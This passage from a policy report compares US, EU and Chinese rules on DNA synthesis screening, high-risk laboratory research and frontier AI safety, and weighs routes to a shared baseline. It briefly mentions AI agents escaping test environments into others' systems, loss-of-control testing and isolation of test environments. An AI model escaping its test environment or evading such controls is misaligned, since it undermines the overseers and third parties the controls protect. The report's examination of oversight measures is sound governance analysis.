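These points make a monopoly unlikely, but they do not fully answer the objection. Four companies can compete with one another and still share an interest in keeping out a fifth. Even with free software, a company must pay skilled staff to review flagged orders, and Hovde and colleagues acknowledge that this can cost more than the screening tools. Their cost argument is weakest for a new company trying to sell cheap DNA in bulk, the kind of competitor that would most threaten the four.

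Gammack, whose company is not one of the four, also wants a mandate, so support extends beyond the largest suppliers. But the company already screens, so it too has a commercial interest in the law. Companies that a badly designed law would keep from starting cannot give evidence.

The dispute partly confuses two kinds of advantage. A law that takes business from suppliers that refuse to screen is doing its job. A law that takes business from suppliers that would screen but cannot afford the certification is protecting incumbents. The details determine which of these happens:

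- Hovde and colleagues would let a small supplier that works closely with each customer document those checks briefly, instead of building an automated system.
- Hopkins wants public standards from NIST and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers need not develop their own.
- The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer screening and allow faster review for institutions with a good record.

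The last of these would help a university more than a new biotechnology company with no track record, so newcomers should have a way to qualify for the faster route.

Replacing uniform rules with minimum standards does little to answer the capture objection, because the smallest supplier still has to meet them. The risk of capture depends on how much it costs to comply and whether an independent body sets the test.

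In frontier AI, California's revenue threshold spares most start-ups the heavier duties, so companies' influence over the content of the rules is a greater concern. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, which then often write the rules. The White House Accord partly fits this description because it lets signatories set their own minimum internal standards.

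Companies can capture regulators under competing rules as well as common ones. When rules differ, a company can lobby each government separately or threaten to withhold a product from the strictest one. A common rule weakens that threat but gives lobbyists a single target. Open drafting and independent testing would be worth having under either arrangement.

### Democratic choice

Voters in different countries may reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept for a new medicine or a better AI model. An international agreement limits what a later legislature can change, and unelected technical committees may write much of the detail.

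But if every decision is left to national governments, people have no choice about the risks they bear from laboratories and AI developers in other countries, where they cannot vote. An international agreement gives their government some say over those risks, although it binds their own legislature in return.

A common minimum standard limits democratic choice less than uniform rules do, because any country may still be stricter. Voters who want weaker rules can still object that it limits their choice, but this objection is less persuasive when an accident or a released model could harm people everywhere than when the danger stays mainly within their country. Regular review and a right to withdraw would leave later governments some control.

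### Safety rules and political control

The four premises also depend on governments meaning the same thing by harm. China's security assessment for chatbots, for example, includes checks for breaches of socialist values. If an agreement required only that each country "test models for safety before release", China could comply by testing for political content. It could then present censorship as fulfilling an international duty.

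Democracies can misuse safety powers too. Civil liberties advocates have warned that early government access to American models could let officials delay a model's release for political reasons. The EU's Code of Practice covers "harmful manipulation", which comes closer to regulating speech than its rules on weapons or cyberattacks do.

The best safeguard is to define an agreement's scope narrowly. The agreement could cover only help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and state that it creates no duty to restrict opinions. This would avoid endorsing Chinese censorship, though it would not end it.

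Allowing countries to exceed the minimum does not solve this problem, because a government could describe its content rules as extra safety measures. If the parties shared incident reports freely, information about users could reach an agency that also polices speech, so the agreement would need to keep personal data and political content out of the reports.

### Where is the case strongest?

The case for a common minimum is strongest for DNA screening because a customer refused in one country can easily order from another, the check can be narrow, and officials can measure whether a screener works. A list of dangerous sequences also has little to do with political opinion. A common minimum could build on ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, which Zakaria and colleagues describe as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening DNA orders. Chinese suppliers, including BGI and Tsingke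 Biotech, already take part in the industry consortium, according to Hopkins. The timing is also good, because NIST still has to write the American standards and Hopkins expects the EU to adopt its Biotech Act in 2027. The main remaining objection is capture, which careful design can reduce.

The case for common rules on laboratory research is good for basic containment and accident reporting but weak for a list of banned experiments. Each jurisdiction can reduce its own accidents without waiting for the others, and experts still disagree about which experiments are worth the risk. If all three jurisdictions banned a line of research that later proved necessary for a vaccine, no major research system would be left to do it.

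Frontier AI falls between the two, because a released model can spread worldwide in minutes, which makes a common minimum valuable, but the right tests and thresholds are still uncertain. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) warns that frameworks for AI agents start to go out of date before organisations adopt them. A developer can usually comply with American, European and Chinese frontier safety duties at the same time, so the paper's description of the three approaches as "fundamentally incompatible" is too strong for those duties, although the approaches do conflict on political content. It would make more sense to agree first on definitions, incident reports and ways of comparing test results than to choose a single computing threshold or require every developer to pass the same test.

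## What would a shared baseline contain?

Much of the wording for a common baseline already exists in technical standards, industry protocols and voluntary commitments. The texts on DNA synthesis agree that suppliers should check both the sequence and the customer, but leave open details such as the shortest sequence to check. The texts on frontier AI agree that developers should plan for severe risks, test their models, share information about incidents and protect model weights. They differ over who should judge the tests and whether a government may stop a model.

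### The ISO standard for synthetic DNA

ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in March 2024, is mainly a standard for product quality. It sets requirements for the purity, yield and accuracy of synthetic DNA. The final draft, ISO (2023), has about one page out of 29 on biosafety and biosecurity, including a clause on screening sequences.

The standard applies to double-stranded DNA shorter than 10 million base pairs. (A base pair is one letter of DNA and its partner on the opposite strand.) It does not cover RNA or single-stranded DNA, so a supplier could meet it without screening orders for either. The new US policy covers both DNA and RNA.

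Hopkins recommends aligning American screening policy with ISO standards. If a regulation made ISO's screening standard compulsory, its effect would depend on whether each provision says "shall", which ISO uses for requirements, or "should", which it uses for recommendations. Suppliers would also have to buy the standard, for which ISO (2024) charges 159 Swiss francs a copy.

In June 2026 ISO registered a proposal for a third part of the standard, to help suppliers apply the screening clause. Its scope covers nearly everything a common rule would have to settle, including the minimum length to screen, checks on the customer and the intended use, reporting, record-keeping, exempt sequences, intermediaries and benchtop machines (ISO, 2026). It also covers RNA and single-stranded DNA.

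The proposal is at ISO's earliest stage, and its wording leaves its legal weight unclear. The title refers to "requirements", but the scope describes "implementation guidance". If the final text mostly uses "should", a supplier could claim to conform while ignoring much of it. The scope also rules out binding control lists and specific algorithms, so two suppliers could both follow Part 3 and still flag different orders.

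### The industry protocol and the IBBIS tools

Suppliers wrote a common protocol long before ISO did. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, which drew attention to the lack of checks. According to EBRC, five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) three years later and agreed on a Harmonized Screening Protocol, which they updated in 2017.

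The IGSC's launch statement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, sets out a screening protocol with five components. Members compare the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with public reference databases. The other four components are customer checks, record-keeping, refusing and reporting suspicious orders, and compliance with the law.

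Competing companies in several countries, including China, already use the protocol. But it binds only members, and its coverage has been narrower than the new American rule's. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) reported that members at the time screened double-stranded orders longer than 200 base pairs. Screening against a database of regulated pathogens can also miss dangerous sequences from organisms that are on no government's list. ISO's proposed Part 3 would therefore also cover "function-based" screening, which flags a sequence for what it does.

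*Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists four barriers to wider adoption of screening: the cost of developing tools, the need to fit existing commercial practice, differences between countries, and benchtop machines. It introduces the Common Mechanism, a screening program developed in consultation with specialists in DNA synthesis and biosecurity. IBBIS, the biosecurity nonprofit that maps DNA suppliers, now distributes the program for free, so a small supplier in a country with no screening law can check sequences without writing its own software.

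Shared software can align suppliers' practices faster than a treaty, because suppliers that run the same program apply the same definitions. IBBIS also runs a consortium on screening standards, which began consulting in January 2025 and is drafting recommendations to strengthen existing standards.

### Terms that a screening rule must fix

The table sets the positions that suppliers and governments have already taken beside the decisions that remain.

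| Term | Existing positions | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence | 200 base pairs for consortium members in 2017; 50 nucleotides in the US policy | One number, and whether it applies to RNA and single-stranded DNA |
| Sequence of concern | Regulated pathogens in the industry protocol; functions too in ISO's proposed Part 3 | Who keeps the list, and how quickly they can change it |
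| Customer check | Required by the industry protocol and the US policy | What evidence is enough, and whether resellers and later recipients need a check too |
| Verification | NIST will test screeners and suppliers in the United States | Who tests elsewhere, and the pass mark |
| Reporting | To federal authorities in the United States; the industry protocol provides for reports to the authorities | Which agency receives reports in each country, and what it may pass abroad |
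| Benchtop machines | New machines must reject unauthorised jobs under the US policy; ISO's proposed Part 3 would cover them | What to do about machines already in use |

The pass mark is harder to set than the length, because a screener can fail in two ways. It can miss a dangerous order, or it can flag so many harmless ones that staff stop looking carefully. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 deserve investigation. Screener A catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Screener B catches all 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The number of orders that staff must check is:

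A: 9 + (0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 109

B: 10 + (0.05 × 9,990) ≈ 510

If each flagged order costs €100, as RAND assumes, A costs about €10,900 and B about €51,000. One extra catch may well be worth €40,000, but whoever writes the rule has to make that choice openly. A baseline that set only a minimum catch rate would push suppliers towards B without anyone having decided that the delays to legitimate research were acceptable.

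Both rates also depend on agreement about which orders deserve investigation. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype set of test sequences built by an industry working group. The group found accuracy hard to assess, partly because definitions of risk are ambiguous. Hopkins recommends building on the benchmarks NIST is developing, which could supply much of a test set shared by the United States, the EU and China.

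### WHO guidance and the highest-risk experiments

In 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global Guidance Framework for the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, which advises governments, funders and institutions on managing biological risks. No country has to follow it. Its vocabulary may be the part that a shared baseline could use most immediately.

WHO's definition of biosecurity covers measures to protect and control biological agents, data, equipment, skills and information, while the definition in ISO 20688-2 refers only to biological materials. Stealing a computer file that contains the design of a virus would therefore breach biosecurity under WHO's definition but not under ISO's. An agreement that promised "biosecurity measures" without choosing a definition would leave each country free to ignore designs produced by AI.

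A common definition of the highest-risk experiments would need to cover what the experiment could produce, how much harm that could do, and how likely it is. The American policy addresses all three but gives no numbers for likelihood, while European and Chinese rules start from the organism and the laboratory.

Governments could agree on such a definition without agreeing on a ban. They might define the category as work that experts reasonably expect to make a pathogen both spread easily between people and cause severe disease. Altering bird flu so that it spreads between mammals would probably qualify, but routine work with harmless bacteria would not. Each country could then promise that someone independent of the laboratory would review every project in the category before it began, whoever paid for it. The United States could still refuse to fund the work, and Germany could still permit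 it in a secure laboratory.

This promise would still require changes in each place. The United States would need a review for privately funded work, and EU countries would have to consider whether the knowledge was worth the risk as well as whether the building was safe. "Reasonably" would be the hardest word in the definition to interpret, but governments could make it clearer by agreeing on worked examples in advance.

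### The INHR recommendations

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) covers AI and biotechnology together and has support from both American and Chinese organisations. It came out of a dialogue run by INHR, a nonprofit with offices in Geneva, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The dialogue deals mainly with military AI and includes retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries. Its working group on AI and biology, formed in May 2024, met in 2025 in Geneva, in Shanghai and online.

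Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations, counting INHR itself:

- **United States:** the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio.
- **China:** Tianjin University's biosafety research centre, the Horizon Insights Center, a plant science laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, which is also based in Singapore.
- **Europe:** IBBIS in Switzerland, Ailurus in the United Kingdom and Alethia in Poland.
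- **Elsewhere:** St Petersburg State University in Russia, the United Services Institution of India, and a trade and development centre based in Guinea and Switzerland.

No government or leading AI developer is on the list, and Alethia is the only endorser based in the EU. The Washington think tank helped with the drafting, but its policy is not to endorse documents. The text does not necessarily reflect the views of everyone in the dialogue. The list is therefore evidence that informed people in rival countries can agree on wording, but not that their governments would.

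The most useful part of the 20 recommendations is their scope. They apply to highly capable models, both general-purpose ones and those trained on biological data, so they include the design tools that Californian and European AI law mostly does not cover. They are limited to outcomes that could do great harm worldwide, which keeps political content out of the discussion.

On AI, the group asks governments to routinely require safety evaluations for the most serious biological risks. It wants governments to be able to run their own red-team exercises, and then to fix the problems they find. It warns testers against making a dangerous organism to prove that a model's advice works, and suggests safe substitute experiments. It also recommends assessing models together with the robots and software they connect to, which would cover cases where a user links a well-guarded chat model to an unregulated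 design tool.

On biotechnology, the group recommends screening policies for DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines. It also recommends that governments name an official contact point for AI and biology and share information about threats.

INHR's text becomes vaguer where the participants' interests diverge. Under its recommendations, governments need only "consider" when regulating open-weight models might be appropriate, for example by limiting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. The glossary defines a biological AI model but not "highly capable", "capabilities of concern" or "high-consequence". The recommendations give no computing threshold, sequence length or deadline, and they leave the "appropriate consequences" of a failed evaluation to each government, so a country could adopt all 20 and still have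 weaker rules than another.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the widest company membership of any text on frontier AI. It dates from the summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed at first, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. Others had joined by February 2025.

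A signatory promises to publish a safety framework and to assess severe risks before and during deployment. It must say in advance what level of risk would be "intolerable" and must not develop or deploy a model that exceeds that level. The commitments also include safeguards against theft of unreleased weights and an explanation of any part outsiders play in the assessments.

California's SB 53 makes the promise to publish a framework legally binding, but not the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

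Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that the Seoul commitments define frontier AI by comparison with "the most advanced AI models". This definition stays current as models improve, but unlike a computing threshold, it doesn't let developers calculate in advance whether they are covered. More importantly, each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

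Governments tried to fill that gap at the same summit. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. California and the EU still largely let developers set their own thresholds.

At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, four major developers had voluntarily agreed to let officials test models before release. But by late April 2024, three of them still had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

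### The G7 reporting framework

In 2023, the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers. The OECD, an intergovernmental research and policy body, runs a questionnaire on how companies carry them out. The first round began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. IT-Online reported that more than 50 companies have pledged to complete the revised questionnaire.

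The OECD's revised questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, covers most of the subjects a baseline would need. It asks how a company sets thresholds for severe risk, who can approve a release and on what evidence, whether outsiders test the models, and with whom the company shares incident reports. It also asks whether test environments are isolated and whether they restrict internet access, the controls most directly relevant to the escapes of AI agents in 2026.

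But the questionnaire collects descriptions and sets no minimum safety standard. A company that has no way of receiving or sharing incident reports can tick "No", and one without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead. Two honest reports could therefore describe very different levels of safety, and the reader would have to judge which was adequate.

The framework could still save work if regulators in several countries accepted its format, because a developer could then reuse one set of answers. However, OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that eligibility depends on where an organisation is based, which limits membership. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, had a Chinese signatory from the start.

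### Amodei's legislative outline

The most demanding of the three texts on frontier AI comes from a developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, all of which would apply only to frontier companies.

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses alignment, monitoring and security each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It reports serious incidents.
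2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
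4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** A developer may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures have improved to match.

According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the second principle includes outside attempts to breach the company's protection of its weights and technical secrets.

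Amodei would judge models by ability instead of capping computing power, and would leave the thresholds to an expert agency. But his essay gives no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out, so its most important numbers are missing. Anthropic's own trial of the waiting period will last 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei, the company's chief executive, recommends a much longer period for the law.

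Under the outline, federal law would be a baseline that states could exceed in most areas. A company that complied with it could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Both features would suit an international agreement. However, Amodei combines the safety rules with tighter controls on chips and on remote access from China to data centres, so the Chinese government could hardly accept the whole package.

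The principle on embedded evaluators has the best evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by questioning a model. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit from the rule, but the timing of the intrusion supports its argument.

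The objections concern enforcement and independence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the outline but doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a reluctant company from gaming it. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework for SB 53 and kept a separate safety policy of its own. He adds that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Hot Air alleges that the evaluators would come from a circle of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The allegation is sweeping, but conflicts of interest are a common risk in auditing, and rules such as the EU's for its outside experts can reduce that risk.

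Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that people could not control. A ban would have to define the forbidden ability, so it would face the same difficulty as Amodei's plan, which sets no thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which two representatives from different parties introduced in July 2026, takes a middle position. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds, weight security and release decisions, and to undergo an independent audit each year. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of recent AI spending would need a licensed body to judge whether their framework was adequate. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuseonx warns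 that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay companies as effectively as a ban. Unlike Amodei's outline, the bill would pre-empt some state law.

### Where the frontier AI texts overlap

| | Seoul commitments | G7 questionnaire | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Publish one | Describe how the company classifies and manages risk | Assess risk before training, internal use and release |
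| Testing | Before and during deployment | Say which tests the company uses | Compulsory, by the government or licensed testers |
| Outside evaluation | Explain any part outsiders play | Say whether outsiders test the models | Evaluators inside the company |
| Incidents | Work towards sharing information | Say who receives reports | Report serious incidents |
| Weight security | Invest in safeguards | Describe cybersecurity measures | Outside testers try to break the protection |
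| Who can stop a model | The company | The company | The government |
| Left undefined | "Intolerable" risk | What counts as an adequate answer | The capability thresholds |

All three texts contain the first five elements in some form, but their obligations differ much more than their headings. A company could satisfy the G7 row on outside evaluation with one sentence, while Amodei's version would place outside evaluators in its offices. A baseline that only listed the five headings would be easy to sign but would change little.

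### What the three jurisdictions already require

The last column of this table is a judgement about how close the rules are, based on their present content.

| Element | United States | European Union | China | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written risk framework | Published and followed, under California law | Written for the AI Office, under the Code | Voluntary guidance | Near agreement between the US and EU |
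| Testing before release | Large developers disclose their risk assessments in California | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | Compulsory for many public services, mainly for content | Near agreement that developers should test, but not on what for |
| Outside evaluation | Disclosure in California; a voluntary promise in the White House Accord | Normally expected under the Code; the Commission can also test | The company may assess itself | Contested |
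| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the Code | Cybersecurity incidents; wider AI duties planned | Near agreement on reporting, but not on definitions |
| Security of weights | Described in the framework | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | General network security duties | Near agreement |
| Models used only internally | Regular summaries to California | Disputed | Exempt from the main AI rules | Contested |
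| Power to stop a release | No general power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Assessment and filing before many public launches | Contested |
| DNA screening | Condition of federal funding by October 2027 | Proposed law | No national duty | Near agreement between the US and EU |
| Highest-risk experiments | Funding ban or review | Consent based on containment | Approval for highly pathogenic agents | Contested |

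Securing model weights looks like the easiest requirement to include in a baseline, because developers already want to keep their secrets. In the United States, it may also attract votes from both parties. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects members of Congress to support a law requiring companies to secure their weights, because they fear that China is stealing them. That fear would also make the requirement awkward to negotiate with China, but each country could promise to require strong protection from its own developers without revealing how the protection works. The duty would end for an open-weight model once its developer published the weights.

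A shared definition of a reportable incident matters more than a shared deadline, because the same theft of model weights can require a report to the EU but not to California. A baseline could list a few events that always count as incidents, whether or not anyone has been hurt: the theft of a frontier model's weights, an AI agent's escape from a test into someone else's systems, and the use of a model in a serious attempt to make a biological weapon. Each jurisdiction could keep its own deadline and add other events.

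Outside evaluation is contested partly because it requires access to a company's most valuable property. American developers will not give their model weights to Chinese officials, and Chinese developers have the same reason to refuse American officials, so the evaluators would have to be domestic. The baseline would have to specify what they may see and what they must report, including whether they had access to internal models and to the company's monitoring. Otherwise, a regulator abroad could not tell whether an evaluator had spent months inside the company or a week with the finished product.

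## How could the three jurisdictions agree, and what stands in the way?

The United States, the European Union and China could bring their rules closer without a comprehensive agreement. Foreign suppliers may have to follow a large market's rules to sell there, governments can cite the same technical standard in their laws, and regulators can accept one another's tests. States can also sign a treaty, or act separately and publish evidence of what they did. Several of these routes suit DNA screening. Agreeing on rules for frontier AI is harder, because much of what a government would want to check happens inside companies, and because the United States and China each want to lead. By early December 2026 the two countries had agreed to discuss AI risks and set up a channel for incidents, but had announced no common rule for developers.

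### Rules that spread through trade

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through trade, without other governments having to sign an agreement. A company must follow EU rules to sell in the EU, and if a separate version for other markets would cost more than it saved, the company follows those rules everywhere. For example, EU law required new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own connector, switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023.

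The effect is weaker when a company can easily vary its product. A developer that tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon gets results that apply in every market, but it can switch off a label or filter outside Europe. The EU's testing duties are therefore more likely to spread than its labelling rules. A company can also keep a product out of the European market, as Apple did when it kept Siri AI off European iPhones.

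American purchasing conditions could do the same for DNA. From October 2027, a foreign supplier will need certification to sell to laboratories that buy with federal life sciences money. The US standards agency, NIST, could check such a supplier by sending it test orders, without inspecting its premises. Suppose the supplier wrongly accepts one in ten orders of the kind being tested. The chance that it would stop 30 independent test orders in a row is:

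0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

Thirty refusals would therefore be good evidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent, provided the supplier cannot tell the tests from ordinary orders.

Countries that import a rule this way had no part in writing it, which is a political drawback. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory towards American companies.

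### One standard cited in several laws

Other countries can help shape a technical standard. Standards bodies from the United States, China and EU member states all take part in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under World Trade Organization rules, members must also base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety.

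Medical devices provide a precedent. The ISO 10993 series describes how to test whether the materials in a device could harm the body. The US Food and Drug Administration recognises much of it, European standards bodies have adopted it, and China has a national version. A regulator can choose to accept only parts of the series or keep using an older edition, but manufacturers in all three places use largely the same methods.

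Independent certifiers usually check compliance by examining a company's procedures and records. Because the company pays the certifiers, a regulator still needs to check them. For frontier AI, a standard could specify how to run and report a test even if governments have not yet agreed on what result should stop a release.

### One test accepted by several regulators

Under the OECD's system for Mutual Acceptance of Data, participating countries must accept a chemical safety test done in any one of them if it followed agreed methods and laboratory practices. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. Inspectors in each country monitor the laboratories, and teams from other countries periodically evaluate the inspectors. Some countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, take part.

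Separating test results from the decisions based on them would suit AI. The EU and the United States could accept the same measurement of how much a model helps with virology, even if only one of them then allowed the model's release.

Building the necessary trust can take decades. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of medicine factories. They audited each other's inspectorates and did not finish recognising each other's inspections of factories making human medicines, across all EU member states, until 2019.

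Article 39 of the AI Act already lets testing bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU assess whether high-risk AI systems comply. It does not cover general-purpose models, so the Commission would need another arrangement to rely on American or Chinese tests of frontier models.

### Treaties

A treaty binds a state in international law once the state has ratified it, and later governments cannot drop it as easily as an executive policy. In the United States, ratification normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The EU and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights in September 2024, but China did not. Signing alone did not oblige the EU or the United States to carry out the convention.

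Whether compliance with a treaty can be checked depends on what the parties agree to. Inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention visit declared industrial sites, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme. A frontier AI treaty without inspections could fail in the same way, because a state could sign it and keep training prohibited models in a closed data centre.

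### Acting separately and showing the evidence

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act together, as in arms control, where a state that disarms alone may become weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side independently does something it already has reason to do and provides evidence that it has done so. Doing this repeatedly can gradually build trust.

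The invented scores below illustrate why the distinction matters. Country A loses 1 point and gains 3 by screening DNA orders, and gains another 2 if country B screens them. With a pause in frontier training, A gains 3 if both countries pause, loses 4 if it falls behind and gains 4 if it gets ahead.

| Country A's choice | If B does the same thing A is considering | If B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders | 4 | 2 |
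| Do not screen | 2 | 0 |
| Pause frontier training | 3 | −4 |
| Do not pause | 4 | 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by screening. A also does better by continuing to train in either case, even though both countries would prefer a joint pause to a race. A pause therefore requires reliable checks, while screening can start without them. The result depends on the scores, however. A government that thought its next model might escape human control would score continuing to train much lower, and might pause alone.

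Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for governments acting separately. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced large withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons without negotiating a treaty. The cuts came quickly, but the two sides had not agreed on a way to verify them, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

### Where the three can meet

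No existing venue combines all three jurisdictions, a mandate for frontier safety and the power to make binding rules.

| Venue | Membership | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, EU, UK, Japan and Kenya, but not China | Develop and compare tests; no binding rules |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scientific panel | The dialogue is open to all UN members; the panel consists of independent experts | Discuss policy and assess evidence |
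| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China and developing countries mainly; no US or EU member | Train people, share technology and coordinate policy |
| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | Exchange views and information |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The US, China and every EU member state | Binding duties, but no inspectorate |
| ISO | National standards bodies | Voluntary standards that laws can cite |

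The network of institutes renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. It could develop common testing methods for the United States and the EU, but China would need to join or run comparable tests separately.

China's main new venue is WAICO, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 38, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's priorities as helping countries build AI capacity,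 matching the supply of technology with demand, and supporting the UN. These aims may appeal to governments with little computing power, but they do not include a common test for frontier models.

WAICO has held its first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be pluralist in practice or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

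### What the three governments want from global rules

The Trump administration favours bilateral talks and resists global regulation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration had already promised in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. Trump repeated in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although he also said people had to watch the technology and be careful with it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

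These statements do not rule out agreements with a narrow purpose. Trump objects to global control of AI, but not to every international safeguard. In 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, including by developing an AI verification system.

China presents the UN as the main forum. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, and opposes exclusive groups and barriers to the supply of AI technology. China's ambassador to Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China would gain influence from a body it founded and hosts, so the United States has reason to hesitate even if it accepts WAICO's stated aims.

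The EU wants international cooperation but starts from its own law. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office must take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice. In October 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that AI risks did not stop at the EU's borders and that the Commission was addressing them with like-minded partners in the UN, G7, G20 and OECD. He also denied that the Commission had received a formal invitation to WAICO, the Russian news agency Interfax reported in *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*.

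The EU has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains. According to the Cypriot outlet Philenews in *Κίνα προς ΕΕ*, the US was preparing in August to warn the group's participants that they could not also belong to WAICO. If countries have to choose, neither organisation can bring the three jurisdictions together. Countries can work through ISO and the UN bodies without making that choice.

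### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

The United States and China announced more detail after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), established a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and promised a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese text was almost the same, but used "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence.

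InfoCom reported in September that no start date had been announced for the AI safety channel Trump and Xi agreed to set up, and that the White House had not said which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. Trump also ruled out a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and did not want to open American AI work to China (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

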